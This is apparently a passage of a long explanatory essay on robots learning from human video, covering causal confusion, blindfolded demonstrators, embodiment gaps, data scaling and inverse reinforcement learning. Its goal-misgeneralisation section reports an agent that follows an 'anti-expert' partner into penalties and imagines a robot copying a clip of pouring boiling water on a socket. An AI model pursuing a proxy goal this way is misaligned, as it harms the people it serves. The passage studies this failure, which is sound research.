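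and its choice is evidence of nothing. In the notation of causal inference, the first quantity is a probability given that someone *opens* the left box, and the second is a probability given *do*(open left), meaning that the action was set without regard to where the key was.

The recordings also don't show what to do after opening an empty box. A person would try the other box, but a cloned policy may do anything, including reach for a key that isn't there. The tea clip could easily have the same flaw. If the kitchen has two unlabelled tins and only one holds tea, the person reaches straight for the right tin, and the robot learns to spoon whatever it finds into the cup.

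*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) uses a version of this puzzle with a prize and a frog. The paper calls the resulting errors *self-delusions*, which occur when a model treats its own actions as evidence about the world. In one of its examples, an imagined chatbot in a fast-food restaurant says that cheeseburgers are on the menu. A customer corrects it, but it later repeats the claim, partly because it treats its own earlier statement as evidence.

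Delusions can grow when the learner acts repeatedly. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knew which machine was best chose it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A learner who didn't know this then imitated the expert for 20 rounds.

Suppose the learner tries machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its own choice as though the expert had made it, the choice counts in favour of machine 3 by a factor of 0.6/0.1 = 6, compared with any other machine. The loss counts against machine 3 by a factor of 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. Together these give

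$$6 \times \tfrac13 = 2$$

so each time the learner plays machine 3 and loses, the odds it gives to machine 3 against any other machine double. If it ignores its choice and counts only the result, the odds fall to a third. In Ortega and colleagues' three sample runs of the first kind, the learner mostly stuck with a wrong machine in two. In three runs of the second kind, it ended up playing mainly the best machine every time.

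### Why more recordings don't help

The learner should treat what it observes as evidence and its own past actions as interventions. To do this, it needs a model of what the demonstrator knew, which ordinary recordings don't supply. Ortega and colleagues point out that even a dataset containing every possible sequence of events wouldn't solve the problem, because someone with the hidden knowledge produced every sequence. They describe learning to adapt from such recordings alone as an open problem.

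If the expert is available, the learner can choose its own actions during training while the expert, who knows where the key is, says what she would have done at each step. Training penalises the learner for giving her action a low probability. If the learner opens an empty box, the expert would open the other one next, which gives the learner the example that the recordings lacked. The procedure resembles DAgger, which helps a clone that makes mistakes in unfamiliar situations but would be of little use to one that predicted the expert perfectly. This procedure is useful even to a perfect predictor, because the expert's hidden knowledge would still mislead it.

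The problem is often small. If the boxes were made of glass, the robot could see the key and would learn nothing new from its own choice. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible wherever the observations reveal enough about the task and the expert's intentions. A video of someone stacking bricks probably meets this condition, but a video of someone seasoning a soup she has just tasted doesn't, because the robot can't see what the soup tasted like.

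*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) connects this problem to the dashboard light by treating the road hazard as a hidden cause of both the braking and the light. Hidden causes can also distort a learner's predictions about the results of an action. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the example of airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise in the holiday season, so a system trained on sales records may predict that raising the price will increase sales. Changes in fuel prices can help separate the effect of price from the effect of the season, because they affect ticket prices without affecting how many people want to travel, but kitchen video rarely includes a comparable source of variation.

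### Blindfolding the demonstrator

A developer can withhold the hidden knowledge from the demonstrator instead of trying to give it to the learner. If the person with the two boxes doesn't know where the key is, she opens the empty box first half of the time and then tries the other. In her recordings, as in the robot's own attempts, the first box opened holds the key half of the time. The recordings also show what to do when that box is empty.

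Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, tried this with a robot arm that had to push shaped pegs into matching holes. Operators guided the arm using video from cameras on its wrist. In some sessions, software masked the shape of the hole in the operators' view, so they had to try different angles to get the peg in. The training recordings kept the unmasked images. In other sessions, the researchers added random noise to the operators' video instead.

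The policies below learned from demonstrations with a square and a star. The plus and the ellipse were new to them.

| Operator's view | Operator's success | Square | Star | Plus (new) | Ellipse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| Some noise | 96% | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
| More noise | 95% | 92% | 71% | 58% | 62% |
| Heavy noise | 58% | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
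| Hole masked | 100% | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

Operators who could see the hole turned the peg to the correct angle at once, so the clones learned angles that suited a square or a star. Operators who couldn't see the hole searched for the angle, which works for any shape. Clones trained on these masked demonstrations did better even on the shapes used in training, perhaps because they could also recover from small errors in lighting or control. However, too much noise spoiled the demonstrations.

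The researchers found the same pattern in two maze games, where blindfolded players saw only the area around their character. Clones of ordinary and blindfolded players did about equally well on the mazes used in training, but the clones of blindfolded players did better on new ones. Blindfolded players take more steps, which gives a clone more data. To check whether the extra data explained the difference, the researchers trained another clone on more than twice as many demonstrations from ordinary players, and it still did poorly on new mazes.

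Zisselman and colleagues support these results with a bound on how far the clone falls short of the best policy. The term that concerns new tasks grows in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\frac{I}{m}}$$

where m is the number of different tasks demonstrated and I measures how much information about the particular task reaches the demonstrator's decisions. Cutting that information to a quarter reduces this term as much as demonstrating four times as many tasks. The bound assumes that the demonstrator always acts the same way after the same history, that the clone can represent her policy, and that there is a finite number of possible actions. The last assumption doesn't hold for the robot arm, so the peg results go beyond the theory. The approach also depends on the demonstrator still being able to do the task. Searching for a hole is slow but harmless, whereas a blindfolded demonstrator pouring boiling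 water could get hurt.

None of this can repair existing footage. The person in the tea clip knew her own kitchen when she filmed it.

### A compass that works until the wind changes

A developer with a reliable account of what causes what can work out in advance which observations a clone should ignore. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) tested this on a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", in a windy maze. The demonstrator, a trained policy, can observe which way its body is facing. The learner can't, but it has a compass that the wind disturbs. In the recordings, the compass reading correlates with certain turns because the wind affects both. The learner may therefore learn a rule such as "turn right when the compass points east", and walk into walls when the wind changes.

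Tagor and colleagues describe the causes in a diagram and apply a test that identifies which observations are safe to use. In the ant maze, the test excludes the compass. A second set of mazes has a humanoid robot, with earth tremors in place of wind and a vibration sensor in place of the compass. The table's last column gives the better of two new methods that exclude the unreliable sensor and let the learner practise in the simulator.

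| Maze | Demonstrator | Ordinary cloning | Cloning without the sensor | Better new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6% | 0.0% | 77.9% | 90.7% |
| Ant, large | 55.9% | 0.0% | 39.8% | 58.9% |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8% | 5.4% | 10.4% | 24.7% |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |

Tagor and colleagues write that every method that uses the unreliable sensor fails catastrophically. The ant results are dramatic, but the results from the large humanoid maze don't support this claim for ordinary cloning. The demonstrator rarely succeeds in that maze, and all the cloned policies succeed about as often as it does.

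During training, while the wind still matched the demonstrations, the learners that used the sensor did about as well as those that ignored it, and sometimes better. A developer who tested a robot only in conditions like those in the recordings would have no reason to suspect a problem.

The method assumes that someone already knows the causal diagram, that causes act within a short time, and that the diagram is the same at every step. These assumptions are reasonable for a simulator whose designers wrote the rules. For web video, nobody has a diagram linking the steam, the phone and the tap on the lid to the person's decisions, and drawing one would require much of the knowledge the robot was supposed to get from the video.

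### Following the wrong leader

A learner can also depend on the demonstrator herself. Bhoopchand and colleagues built agents to study *cultural transmission*, the passing of knowledge from one individual to another. In an example from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind gave one of these agents a bad teacher.

The agent moves through a simulated 3D landscape with obstacles and coloured spheres. It has to visit the spheres in a particular order, which changes randomly between episodes. It earns a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one, and it can observe the rewards it has received. In training, a second character controlled by a program sometimes visits the spheres in the correct order and may disappear partway through. The agent gets no reward for following this partner, although it is also trained to predict the partner's relative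 position.

By trial and error, the agent learned to follow the partner and remember the route after the partner had gone. With a good partner, it usually visited the spheres correctly on its first try. Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and kept collecting penalties, which brought its total well below zero. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

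The reward was correct throughout training, but the rules "visit the spheres in the right order" and "go where the partner goes" produced the same reward. The partner was never wrong, so the agent had little reason to learn that a penalty means the partner can't be trusted. Shah and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal that matched the intended one only in training. They contrast it with a simpler failure. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, but it lost far less reward than when it competently followed the anti-expert.

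They define a system as having a goal if its behaviour looks like a good attempt to achieve it, so they aren't claiming that the agent has an inner wish to follow. Most of their other examples were built to show the effect, and they say such examples give little information about how often it happens in practice. The partner-following agent is more informative because Bhoopchand and colleagues hadn't designed it to fail.

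One remedy is to train with a wider range of partners, including unreliable ones, so that blindly following a partner no longer reliably earns reward. Another experiment by Shah and colleagues suggests that variety can work. An agent in a grid world had to collect apples while avoiding monsters, and could pick up shields for protection. When training episodes lasted 25 steps, monsters were almost always around, and the agent learned to favour shields. In longer tests, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples even after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had experienced time without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200 steps. But it is hard to know beforehand which kind of variety will matter.

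### One video as the instruction

Some robots now depend on a demonstrator every time they are used. Skild S1, a robot system from 2026, takes a single video as its instruction, so whoever supplies the video sets the task. A user who wants tea could show it the tea clip instead of describing the task.

This makes robots much easier to instruct, but it means that what to copy has to be worked out when the robot is used, rather than by the developer beforehand. With only one clip, the robot can't compare demonstrations to rule out incidental details. The person in the clip may also have known things that the robot's user doesn't, such as which tin held the tea.

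The partner in DeepMind's landscape suggests a further risk. If every clip used to train such a robot shows a task worth doing, then "do what the clip shows" and "do what the clip shows if it makes sense here" predict the same actions, and nothing in the training favours the second rule. A robot that learned the first would follow a clip of someone pouring boiling water over a plug socket as readily as the tea clip. DeepMind's agent learned in a simple simulation, so its behaviour doesn't show what Skild S1 or any other robot would do. Once someone has decided which clips a robot shouldn't follow, a developer could test the robot by showing it those clips, and could include some in training, labelled with what the robot should do instead.

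## Copying across different bodies: movements or results

Even when a robot should follow a clip, its developers have to decide what following it means, because the robot and the demonstrator have different bodies. The person in the tea clip has five fingers on each hand, skin that feels heat, and an elbow she can tuck in beside a cupboard. Many robot arms end in a gripper with two stiff fingers and can't repeat her movements exactly, so developers have to choose which of the robot's movements count as equivalent to hers.

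Chrystopher Nehaniv and Kerstin Dautenhahn, who studied imitation in animals and robots, used the term *correspondence problem* for the difficulty of imitating a demonstrator with a different body. In their account, the demonstrator passes through a series of subgoals, and the imitator has to find actions that take its own body through corresponding subgoals. The subgoals may be postures, actions or effects on the world, and the imitator's designer has to choose which kind to use.

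Aris Alissandrakis and colleagues explored the problem using chess pieces that imitate one another. Suppose a queen moves three squares forward and a knight starting from the same square has to copy her. In one move, the knight can go two squares forward and one to the side, which puts it next to the queen's final square. In three moves it can land on that square, but it has to zigzag to get there. The three moves are the better copy if the destination matters, but if the path matters the single move is better, because it stays closer to the queen's. A bishop starting from the same square could never reach the queen's destination, because bishops stay on one colour and that square is the other colour.

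Roboticists call the differences in shape, strength, senses and viewpoint between demonstrator and learner the *embodiment gap*.

### What children and chimpanzees copy

Experimenters can test whether observers copy movements or results by controlling how the demonstrator moves and how much of the effect the observer can see. In the light-panel experiment by Gergely, Bekkering and Király, 69% of infants used their foreheads, as the adult had, when her hands were free, compared with 21% when her hands were covered. The usual explanation is that the infants considered her reasons for using her forehead. Markus Paulus and colleagues later proposed a physical explanation that doesn't require infants to consider those reasons. An infant has to lean on its hands to lower its head to the table, so it can match only the adult whose hands are on the table.

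In a 2005 study, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten tested whether young chimpanzees and children would copy a useless step. A demonstrator poked a stick into a hole in the top of a puzzle box, then into a hole in the front, and pulled out a reward. The first step did nothing because a barrier inside the box kept the stick away from the reward. When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees usually copied both steps. When it was transparent and they could see the barrier, they mostly skipped the first step. Children aged three and four copied both steps with either box.

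In 2007 Derek Lyons, Andrew Young and Frank Keil tried to stop children from copying an adult's unnecessary actions. They first praised children aged three to five for pointing out silly steps, such as tapping a jar with a feather before opening it. The children then watched an adult open unfamiliar boxes and still copied the useless steps, even when they were told to leave out anything unnecessary. They copied much less when the useless step involved an object that wasn't connected to the box. Lyons and colleagues concluded that children automatically assume an adult's deliberate actions help cause the result, unless that is physically implausible. Other psychologists think children copy useless steps mainly to fit in.

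The tap on the kettle lid is like the poke into the opaque box, because the clip doesn't show whether it does anything.

### Rebuilding the hand and the object

The most literal robotic method tracks the person's hand in the video and works out how a robot hand could move in the same way. *Do as I Do* (Paliwal, Etukuru and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system for ordinary single-camera video. One network estimates the hand's pose in each frame. Another builds a 3D model of the object from one frame, and the system then finds the object's position and orientation in the other frames while keeping its shape fixed. The system also brings the hand and the object to the same scale.

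Matching the fingertips gives a first guess at the robot's movements. This guess doesn't account for weight and friction, so a robot that followed it might well drop the object. The system therefore tests variations in a physics simulator. For every half second of motion, it runs up to 32 rounds of 1,024 variations each and favours those that score best over the next three seconds. The search produces robot demonstrations, complete with actions, which a developer could then use to train a policy by cloning.

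The score gives a weight of 1.0 to the object's position, 0.1 to the hand's position and 0.01 to the angles of the finger joints, and also includes rotation and some penalties. Billard and colleagues' formula requires weights of this kind. With these weights, an error in the kettle's position counts ten times as much as an equal error in the hand's. The system mostly copies results, but in a narrow sense, because it reconstructs only the hand and one object. For the tea clip, it would follow the kettle's path and ignore the cup. If the robot's cup stood 20 cm further to the left, the robot would pour boiling water onto the counter and still get a high score.

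In simulation, the method succeeded on 71% of 655 motions reconstructed from video, compared with 25% for an earlier method. Most of the improvement came from letting the simulator hold the object in mid-air until the robot hand had gripped it. A motion counted as a success if the object stayed, on average, within 10 cm and about 29 degrees of its reconstructed path. By this measure, a kettle could be 10 cm off course, enough to miss most cups, and still count as a success. Paliwal and colleagues also played ten of the motions on real robot arms, at roughly half speed, after lining up the starting positions by hand.

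Little online video can be used this way. Paliwal and colleagues took 2,000 ten-second clips from a dataset already filtered for hands touching objects. Only 187 showed someone handling an object in a meaningful way, and only 83 passed all their checks. Most of the other rejected clips had a hand or object outside the frame, a cut in the middle, or no activity.

### Treating people as another kind of robot

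A developer can train one network on data from both people and robots instead of converting each video into robot movements. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) started with π0.5, a *vision-language-action model*, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. They recorded 14 hours of people doing household tasks while wearing cameras on their heads and wrists, then trained the model further on an equal mixture of these recordings and robot demonstrations of similar tasks. To compare the two bodies, they reduced each human hand to a single position and orientation, calculated from points on the palm, middle finger and ring finger. The model learned from robot data alone when to open and close its gripper, because it is hard to judge from video how open a hand is.

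The robot demonstrations showed eggs being placed in cartons, but only the human recordings showed them being sorted by colour. Adding the human recordings raised the robot's sorting accuracy from 57% to 78%. The robot could already pick up eggs, so the human recordings mainly supplied the rule for where to put them. Human recordings from an unfamiliar home also raised the robot's success there at tidying a spice rack from 32% to 71%, and a dresser top from 25% to 50%.

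The human recordings didn't help if the model had no robot pretraining, or had pretrained on only a quarter of the available variety of robot scenes and tasks. For the egg and dresser tasks, human recordings were nearly as useful as a similar amount of new data from the robot that would do the job. They were much less useful for clearing a table, where the model scored 65% with data from that robot and 25% with human data.

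*JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 53,000 hours of human video and 8,000 hours of robot recordings, and warns that simply pooling the two makes performance worse. A hand and a gripper can move a cup in the same way with entirely different motor commands. Kareer and colleagues' results are consistent with this because they had already described both bodies by the movement of one point on each arm. *Open-HumanWAM* tested the effect of a shared description by training two networks on the same 1,000 hours of human video, one with the movements converted to common coordinates and one without. After both networks had also trained on robot demonstrations, the conversion raised success in simulated scenes with unfamiliar backgrounds from 43.2% to 52.2%.

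A shared description has to leave something out. To translate a human hand into a two-fingered gripper, *Open-HumanWAM* uses the distance d between the tips of the thumb and index finger:

$$\text{openness} = \frac{d - d_{\text{closed}}}{d_{\text{open}} - d_{\text{closed}}}$$

with results below 0 or above 1 rounded to those limits. If a hand counts as closed at 1 cm and open at 13 cm, a gap of 4 cm makes the gripper a quarter open. The other three fingers don't enter the formula. If the person in the tea clip holds the kettle with those three fingers and points at the cup with her index finger, the formula tells the robot to open its gripper, which would drop the kettle.

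### Predicting the video first

*World-action models* give more weight to how the scene should change, by predicting future video as well as actions. One version in *Open-HumanWAM* first generates the next moments of video and then predicts the movements that would produce them, much as Mirror did in Minecraft. On simulated tasks, a network that worked this way succeeded in 83.6% of attempts in familiar scenes and 58.1% against new backgrounds. A network that predicted actions from the current image alone succeeded in 76.3% and 46.4%.

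Learning from results alone worked badly, and people's hand movements were evidently useful even to a robot with different hands. Networks that learned only to predict human video before training on robot demonstrations succeeded in 13.0% of attempts against new backgrounds. Those that also had to predict the people's hand movements for about half of the video succeeded in 34.8%.

A user can also specify a result with a *goal image*, a picture of how the scene should look afterwards. Without further training, one robot put a bottle in front of a green block or on top of a purple one, depending on the picture. A frame from the end of the tea clip could serve as a goal image, since it shows a full cup and a clean counter, but it wouldn't show whether the tea is hot.

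Some methods follow a few chosen points instead of the whole image. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes a policy that learned from human video to predict the paths of points on the hand and the object. It succeeded in 75.0% of real-world attempts, compared with 1.0% for a standard vision-language-action model. Another method, which follows points on the hand, averaged 86.5% over four tasks, but the survey cautions that it used a simple gripper, so the result is limited evidence about robot hands with many fingers.

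### How much human video there is

In May 2025, Hoque, Huang and colleagues at Apple introduced *EgoDex*, 829 hours of first-person video with precise finger tracking, which they described as the largest dataset of skilled hand use. Datasets have grown quickly since, and human video now far exceeds robot recordings. The table gives figures that Ma, Bi and colleagues collected in *HumanScale* (2026).

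| Dataset | Hours | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| DROID (robots) | 350 | 50 people collecting data for a year |
| AgiBot World (robots) | 2,976 | A fleet of 100 robots |
| Ego4D (people) | 3,670 | 931 people wearing cameras in daily life |
| Egocentric-100K (people) | 100,405 | 14,228 factory workers |
| HumanNet (people) | 1,000,000 | Web video, both first-person and third-person |

*Open-HumanWAM* began with about 104,000 hours of video from several datasets and kept 50,000. Its filters removed footage with barely visible hands, sudden jumps in the estimated movements, or long periods in which the hands hardly moved.

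### Prediction error and completed tasks

Much of the evidence that more human video helps comes from prediction error on unseen recordings, which researchers can calculate without a robot. But a lower error doesn't guarantee better behaviour, as the two Grand Theft Auto policies showed.

In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained networks on between 1,000 and about 20,000 hours of human video. The error in predicting people's hand movements followed a *log-linear law*, meaning that it fell by about the same amount each time the hours doubled. The fit was almost perfect (R² = 0.998). They also tested the networks on a real robot whose hands had 22 movable joints, with tasks such as sorting cards, unscrewing bottle caps and transferring liquid with a syringe. On average, the robot completed more of each task with every increase in human video.

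However, the robot also needed its own demonstrations, 100 for most tasks. The best results came from adding an intermediate training stage, which used video of people (50 hours) and robots (4 hours) doing similar tabletop tasks, filmed from matching viewpoints. After this stage, the robot needed only one robot demonstration to fold a shirt with up to 88% success, although the stage had already included some folding.

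Ma and colleagues asked whether human video is better for pretraining than the same number of hours of robot recordings. They pretrained networks on up to 5,000 hours of one or the other, then trained them all on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations. On tasks outside those demonstrations, the error after pretraining on human video fell from 0.0234 at 100 hours to 0.0204 at 5,000. It roughly followed

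$$\text{error} = a - b \ln D$$

where D is the number of hours and a and b are constants. With robot recordings the error stayed near 0.025, so human video gave an error about 20% lower at 5,000 hours. On tasks from the demonstrations, the two sources were almost equal. Matching the sources by hours may favour people, because they work faster than remotely controlled robots. A hundred hours contained about 45,000 human movement sequences but only 8,000 robot ones.

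In *HumanScale*'s real-robot test, a network pretrained on human video succeeded in 92.5% of attempts with familiar objects and 90.0% with new ones. A network with no pretraining on people or robots succeeded in 40.0% and 0.0%. The abstract also reports these differences, of 52.5 and 90 percentage points, in a sentence about equal amounts of pretraining data, but the real-robot test didn't include a network pretrained on robot recordings.

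*Open-HumanWAM*, by many of the same researchers, made the missing comparison between pretraining on human video and pretraining on robot recordings, using simulation. After 5,000 hours of pretraining and 50 robot demonstrations per task, the networks pretrained on human video succeeded in 52.3% of attempts with new backgrounds, compared with 45.6% for those pretrained on robot recordings. With 100 hours of pretraining, robot recordings gave slightly better results.

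The project also increased the human video from 100 to 50,000 hours. In familiar scenes, the success rate stayed between 87.4% and 89.0%. In scenes with random backgrounds, clutter, lighting and table heights, it rose from 21.5% to 42.9%. That is about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in video, so if the trend continued, the next 8 points would take another 450,000 hours. Dyna-2 has already used a million hours. According to *Open-HumanWAM*, Dyna-2 also found a scaling law for predicting robot actions, and its robots did better at tasks after further training on robot data.

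The gains were smaller in *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which kept the robot data fixed at about 350 hours and increased the human video a hundredfold, to about 1,850 hours. The error in predicting the position of a robot's wrist fell by 10% to 20%, but the errors for wrist rotation and fingertips didn't fall consistently. Success at simulated kitchen tasks rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for a vision-language-action model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for a world-action model, or 13 and 14 more successes in 240 attempts. Either increase could be due to chance, although it is mildly reassuring that both models improved.

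All of these success rates come from networks that also trained on robot data. A network trained only on human video hasn't learned the robot's shape or how its motors respond, so *Open-HumanWAM* concludes that developers can't deploy it directly. The project's most general model trained on about 14,600 hours of robot data and 45,900 hours of human video. It attempted 20 real tasks ten times each, without any demonstrations of them. Adding the human video raised average success from 20.0% to 30.5%, but the robot never opened a hardcover book, plugged in a cable or put an object in a drawer.

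Human video made up about three quarters of that mixture. When the researchers made robot data half of every training batch, success on the ten harder tasks rose from 19% to 27%. They present this as evidence that too much human video can overwhelm what a network learns about the robot's body. But success on the ten easier tasks fell from 42% to 31%, so the overall average fell slightly, to 29%. With ten attempts per task, it is hard to tell which mixture is better.

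### Force, touch, reach and safe distances

Ordinary video doesn't record how hard the person grips, so Paliwal and colleagues search in simulation for any grip that keeps the object on its path. They add random pushes so that the search favours secure grips. Because they treat every object as rigid, a grip that would crush a paper cup could score as well as a gentle one.

Video also doesn't record touch. With one camera, you often can't tell whether a finger is resting on an object or passing in front of it. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this kind of detail explains why more human video didn't reliably improve their predictions for fingertips. A small error can change which part of a finger meets the object, and a robot hand may need to adjust differently from a human hand to keep hold of it. The survey of robot hands lists the scarcity of contact labels among the greatest weaknesses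 of learning from human video. Some researchers now record touch while they film, as in *Ego2Real* (2026), but that can't add touch to videos people have already uploaded.

Ma and colleagues compared samples of human and robot recordings and found that people's hands covered a wider area, while the robots mostly worked in the small space in front of a fixed workstation. If the tea is on a high shelf, a robot that copies the path of the person's wrist may be unable to finish the movement. A robot that copies the result could roll closer if it has wheels, or use a step if it has legs, but the clip contains no example of either.

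A distance that is safe for a person's hand may be too small for a robot's. Suppose the tea-maker's knuckles pass 3 cm from a glass as she reaches for the kettle. If the robot's hand sticks out 4 cm further than hers, it will knock the glass over even though its wrist has followed hers exactly. The robot's elbow may also swing through space that the person's elbow never entered, because Paliwal and colleagues calculate the arm's joint angles separately, after they have found the hand's movements. They replay each motion in a simulated copy of their workspace to check that the arms don't hit each other or the table. That check works for a fixed workspace, but it wouldn't account for a child who walks up to a kitchen counter after the robot has started to pour.

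## Inferring the goal instead of copying the behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, a robot infers a person's reward function and then tries to earn as much of that reward as it can, instead of repeating her actions. If it knew what the tea-maker was trying to achieve, a robot whose hand sticks out further than hers could plan its own safe route to the kettle and leave out the spill. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that developers often prefer this approach to imitation when an agent has to outperform people or work in new surroundings. A reward is also usually much shorter than a policy, and one such as "hot tea in the cup and a dry counter" applies even in kitchens the person has never entered.

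To drop her mistakes, though, the learner has to identify them. For that it needs a *behavioural model*, a rule for how a person's rewards turn into actions. The simplest model assumes that people always choose the best action, which leaves no room for mistakes. A common alternative, *Boltzmann rationality*, assumes that they choose better actions more often:

$$P(a) \propto e^{\beta Q(a)}$$

Here Q(a) is the value of action a, including everything that follows from it, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she picks at random, and at a high β she almost always picks the best. A learner that applied this model to many clips could treat the spill as a random mistake, because she rarely spills. But if she taps the lid every morning, the learner would conclude that she values tapping the lid. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that repeated mistakes mislead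 a learner that expects only random ones.

### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

Even if a person never made mistakes, her behaviour could fit more than one goal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) recounts a difficulty that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell raised in 2000, when they introduced the method. If every outcome earns the same reward, all actions are equally good, so whatever the person did was optimal. A constant reward therefore fits the tea clip perfectly but gives the robot no reason to make tea.

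Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change anyone's choices. The ambiguity matters when two different purposes would lead to the same behaviour in the recording. If the kitchen contains tea bags but no coffee, a person who wants tea and a person who wants any hot drink will both make tea.

Watching someone in more situations can help reveal their goal. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows that infinitely many rewards fit the behaviour seen in one task, but that two rewards which lead to the same behaviour in every possible task can differ only by a constant added everywhere. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that if people's choices include a known kind of randomness, their behaviour in two sufficiently different environments can reveal the reward up to a constant. An experimenter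 could put coffee beside the tea, or empty the kettle, and watch what the person does. Web video shows many kitchens, but usually with a different person in each, and those people may want different things.

These results also assume that the learner already knows how rewards turn into choices. Suppose that someone picks the left of two cups 80% of the time. Under Boltzmann rationality,

$$\beta\,(r_{\text{left}} - r_{\text{right}}) = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} \approx 1.39$$

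so her behaviour fixes β multiplied by the gap between the rewards, but neither number separately.

| β | Reward gap (left minus right) | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | She prefers the left cup |
| 2 | 0.69 | She prefers the left cup half as strongly but follows her preference more reliably |
| −1 | −1.39 | She prefers the right cup but tends to choose what she likes less |

All three explanations predict 80%, so watching her choose another thousand times won't distinguish them. Confusing β = 1 with β = 2 matters little, since a robot should hand her the left cup either way. If β is −1, it should hand her the cup on the right. A negative β is a reasonable description of someone who checks her phone every two minutes while trying to work and wishes she didn't, though it seems implausible for cups.

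### Why the simplest explanation can be the wrong one

Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several explanations for the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour would identify the right purpose. They split each explanation into a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into actions and includes the person's biases and mistakes. The table applies their argument to the tea clip.

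| What she wants | How she chooses | What a robot pursuing that reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Tea and a dry counter | Mostly well, with some slips and habits | Make tea without the spill |
| Nothing | She would act this way whatever she wanted | Nothing in particular |
| To make exactly the movements she made | Perfectly | Repeat them all, including the spill |
| To avoid exactly those movements | As badly as possible | Anything else |
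| No tea and a wet counter | Mostly badly | Keep the tea bag dry and the counter wet |

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation that reproduces her behaviour has to contain enough information to generate it, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The three explanations in the middle of the table consist of that program and a few extra lines, so they are among the simplest possible.

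The sensible explanation in the top row probably needs a much longer description, because it has to specify which actions were mistakes and how large they were. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of those people's preferences would have to state the size of this effect and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They support their conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer with arguments of this kind, not a proof. But the problem with the bottom row doesn't depend on the conjecture, because the bottom row is just the top row with the reward and the planner both reversed, which adds about two minus signs to the description.

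More footage wouldn't help, because the problem remains even if the learner knows what the person would do in every situation. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either. It would help to give the learner what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They argue that people must already share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about when somebody else is making a mistake. Assuming that β is positive is enough to rule out the perverse explanation of the cups, but it doesn't explain the tap on the lid.

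Information about how someone decides could also help identify their goal. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's confident bet. She may want his money and have worked out that his cards are probably weaker. Or she may want to charm him by losing, and have taken his confidence as a sign that his cards are stronger. The two rewards are exact opposites and lead to the same call through different reasoning, but a video records only the call.

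I would be wrong to treat this as a proof that robots can't learn to make tea.

Developers know before they film anything that people usually make tea to drink it, which rules out most of the entries in the table. The argument matters more for details that developers have no firm opinion about, and for systems meant to learn what people value in general.

### Wrong models of people

A learner with the wrong model of a person's behaviour can be confident and mistaken about her goal. The model may be wrong about what she knew or what options she had. If she tips an empty kettle because she thinks it is full, a learner that assumes she knew it was empty has to conclude that she likes tipping empty kettles. If she picks the smaller of two cups because the larger one is cracked, a learner that doesn't detect the crack will infer that she prefers small cups.

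Procrastination can also mislead a learner about a person's goals. Someone who means to descale her kettle may put it off every day for a week. If the learner's model of her leaves out procrastination, it implies that she would have done it on the first day if it were worth doing, so the learner infers that she doesn't care about it. Owain Evans and colleagues built models that allow for this sort of inconsistency and infer it together with the person's preferences.

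Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee the right purpose either. Suppose the tea-maker stands beside the cup for four minutes while the tea brews, then spends a second adding milk. A model that assumes she enjoys standing in kitchens predicts her behaviour correctly for 240 of the 241 seconds. A model that correctly assumes she is waiting for the tea, but expects her to stop after three minutes, is right for only about 180. A learner that chose the more accurate model would infer the wrong purpose.

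Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, asked how wrong a behavioural model can be before the inferred reward becomes badly wrong. They found that in the worst case almost any error is enough. One of their results concerns the *discount factor*, the number by which a person multiplies a reward's value for each step she has to wait. An invented example shows how a tiny mistake can matter. Suppose that her discount factor is 0.99, and that lifting the kettle earns her 990 points but costs her 1,000 points one step later. To her, the pair is worth

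$$990 - 0.99 \times 1000 = 0$$

so it doesn't affect her behaviour, and her behaviour can't reveal whether her reward includes it. With a discount factor of 0.98, the same pair is worth 10 points. If a cup of tea is worth one point, a robot that used 0.98 would value lifting the kettle ten times as much as the tea. Larger payments would make even a smaller difference in the discount factor matter.

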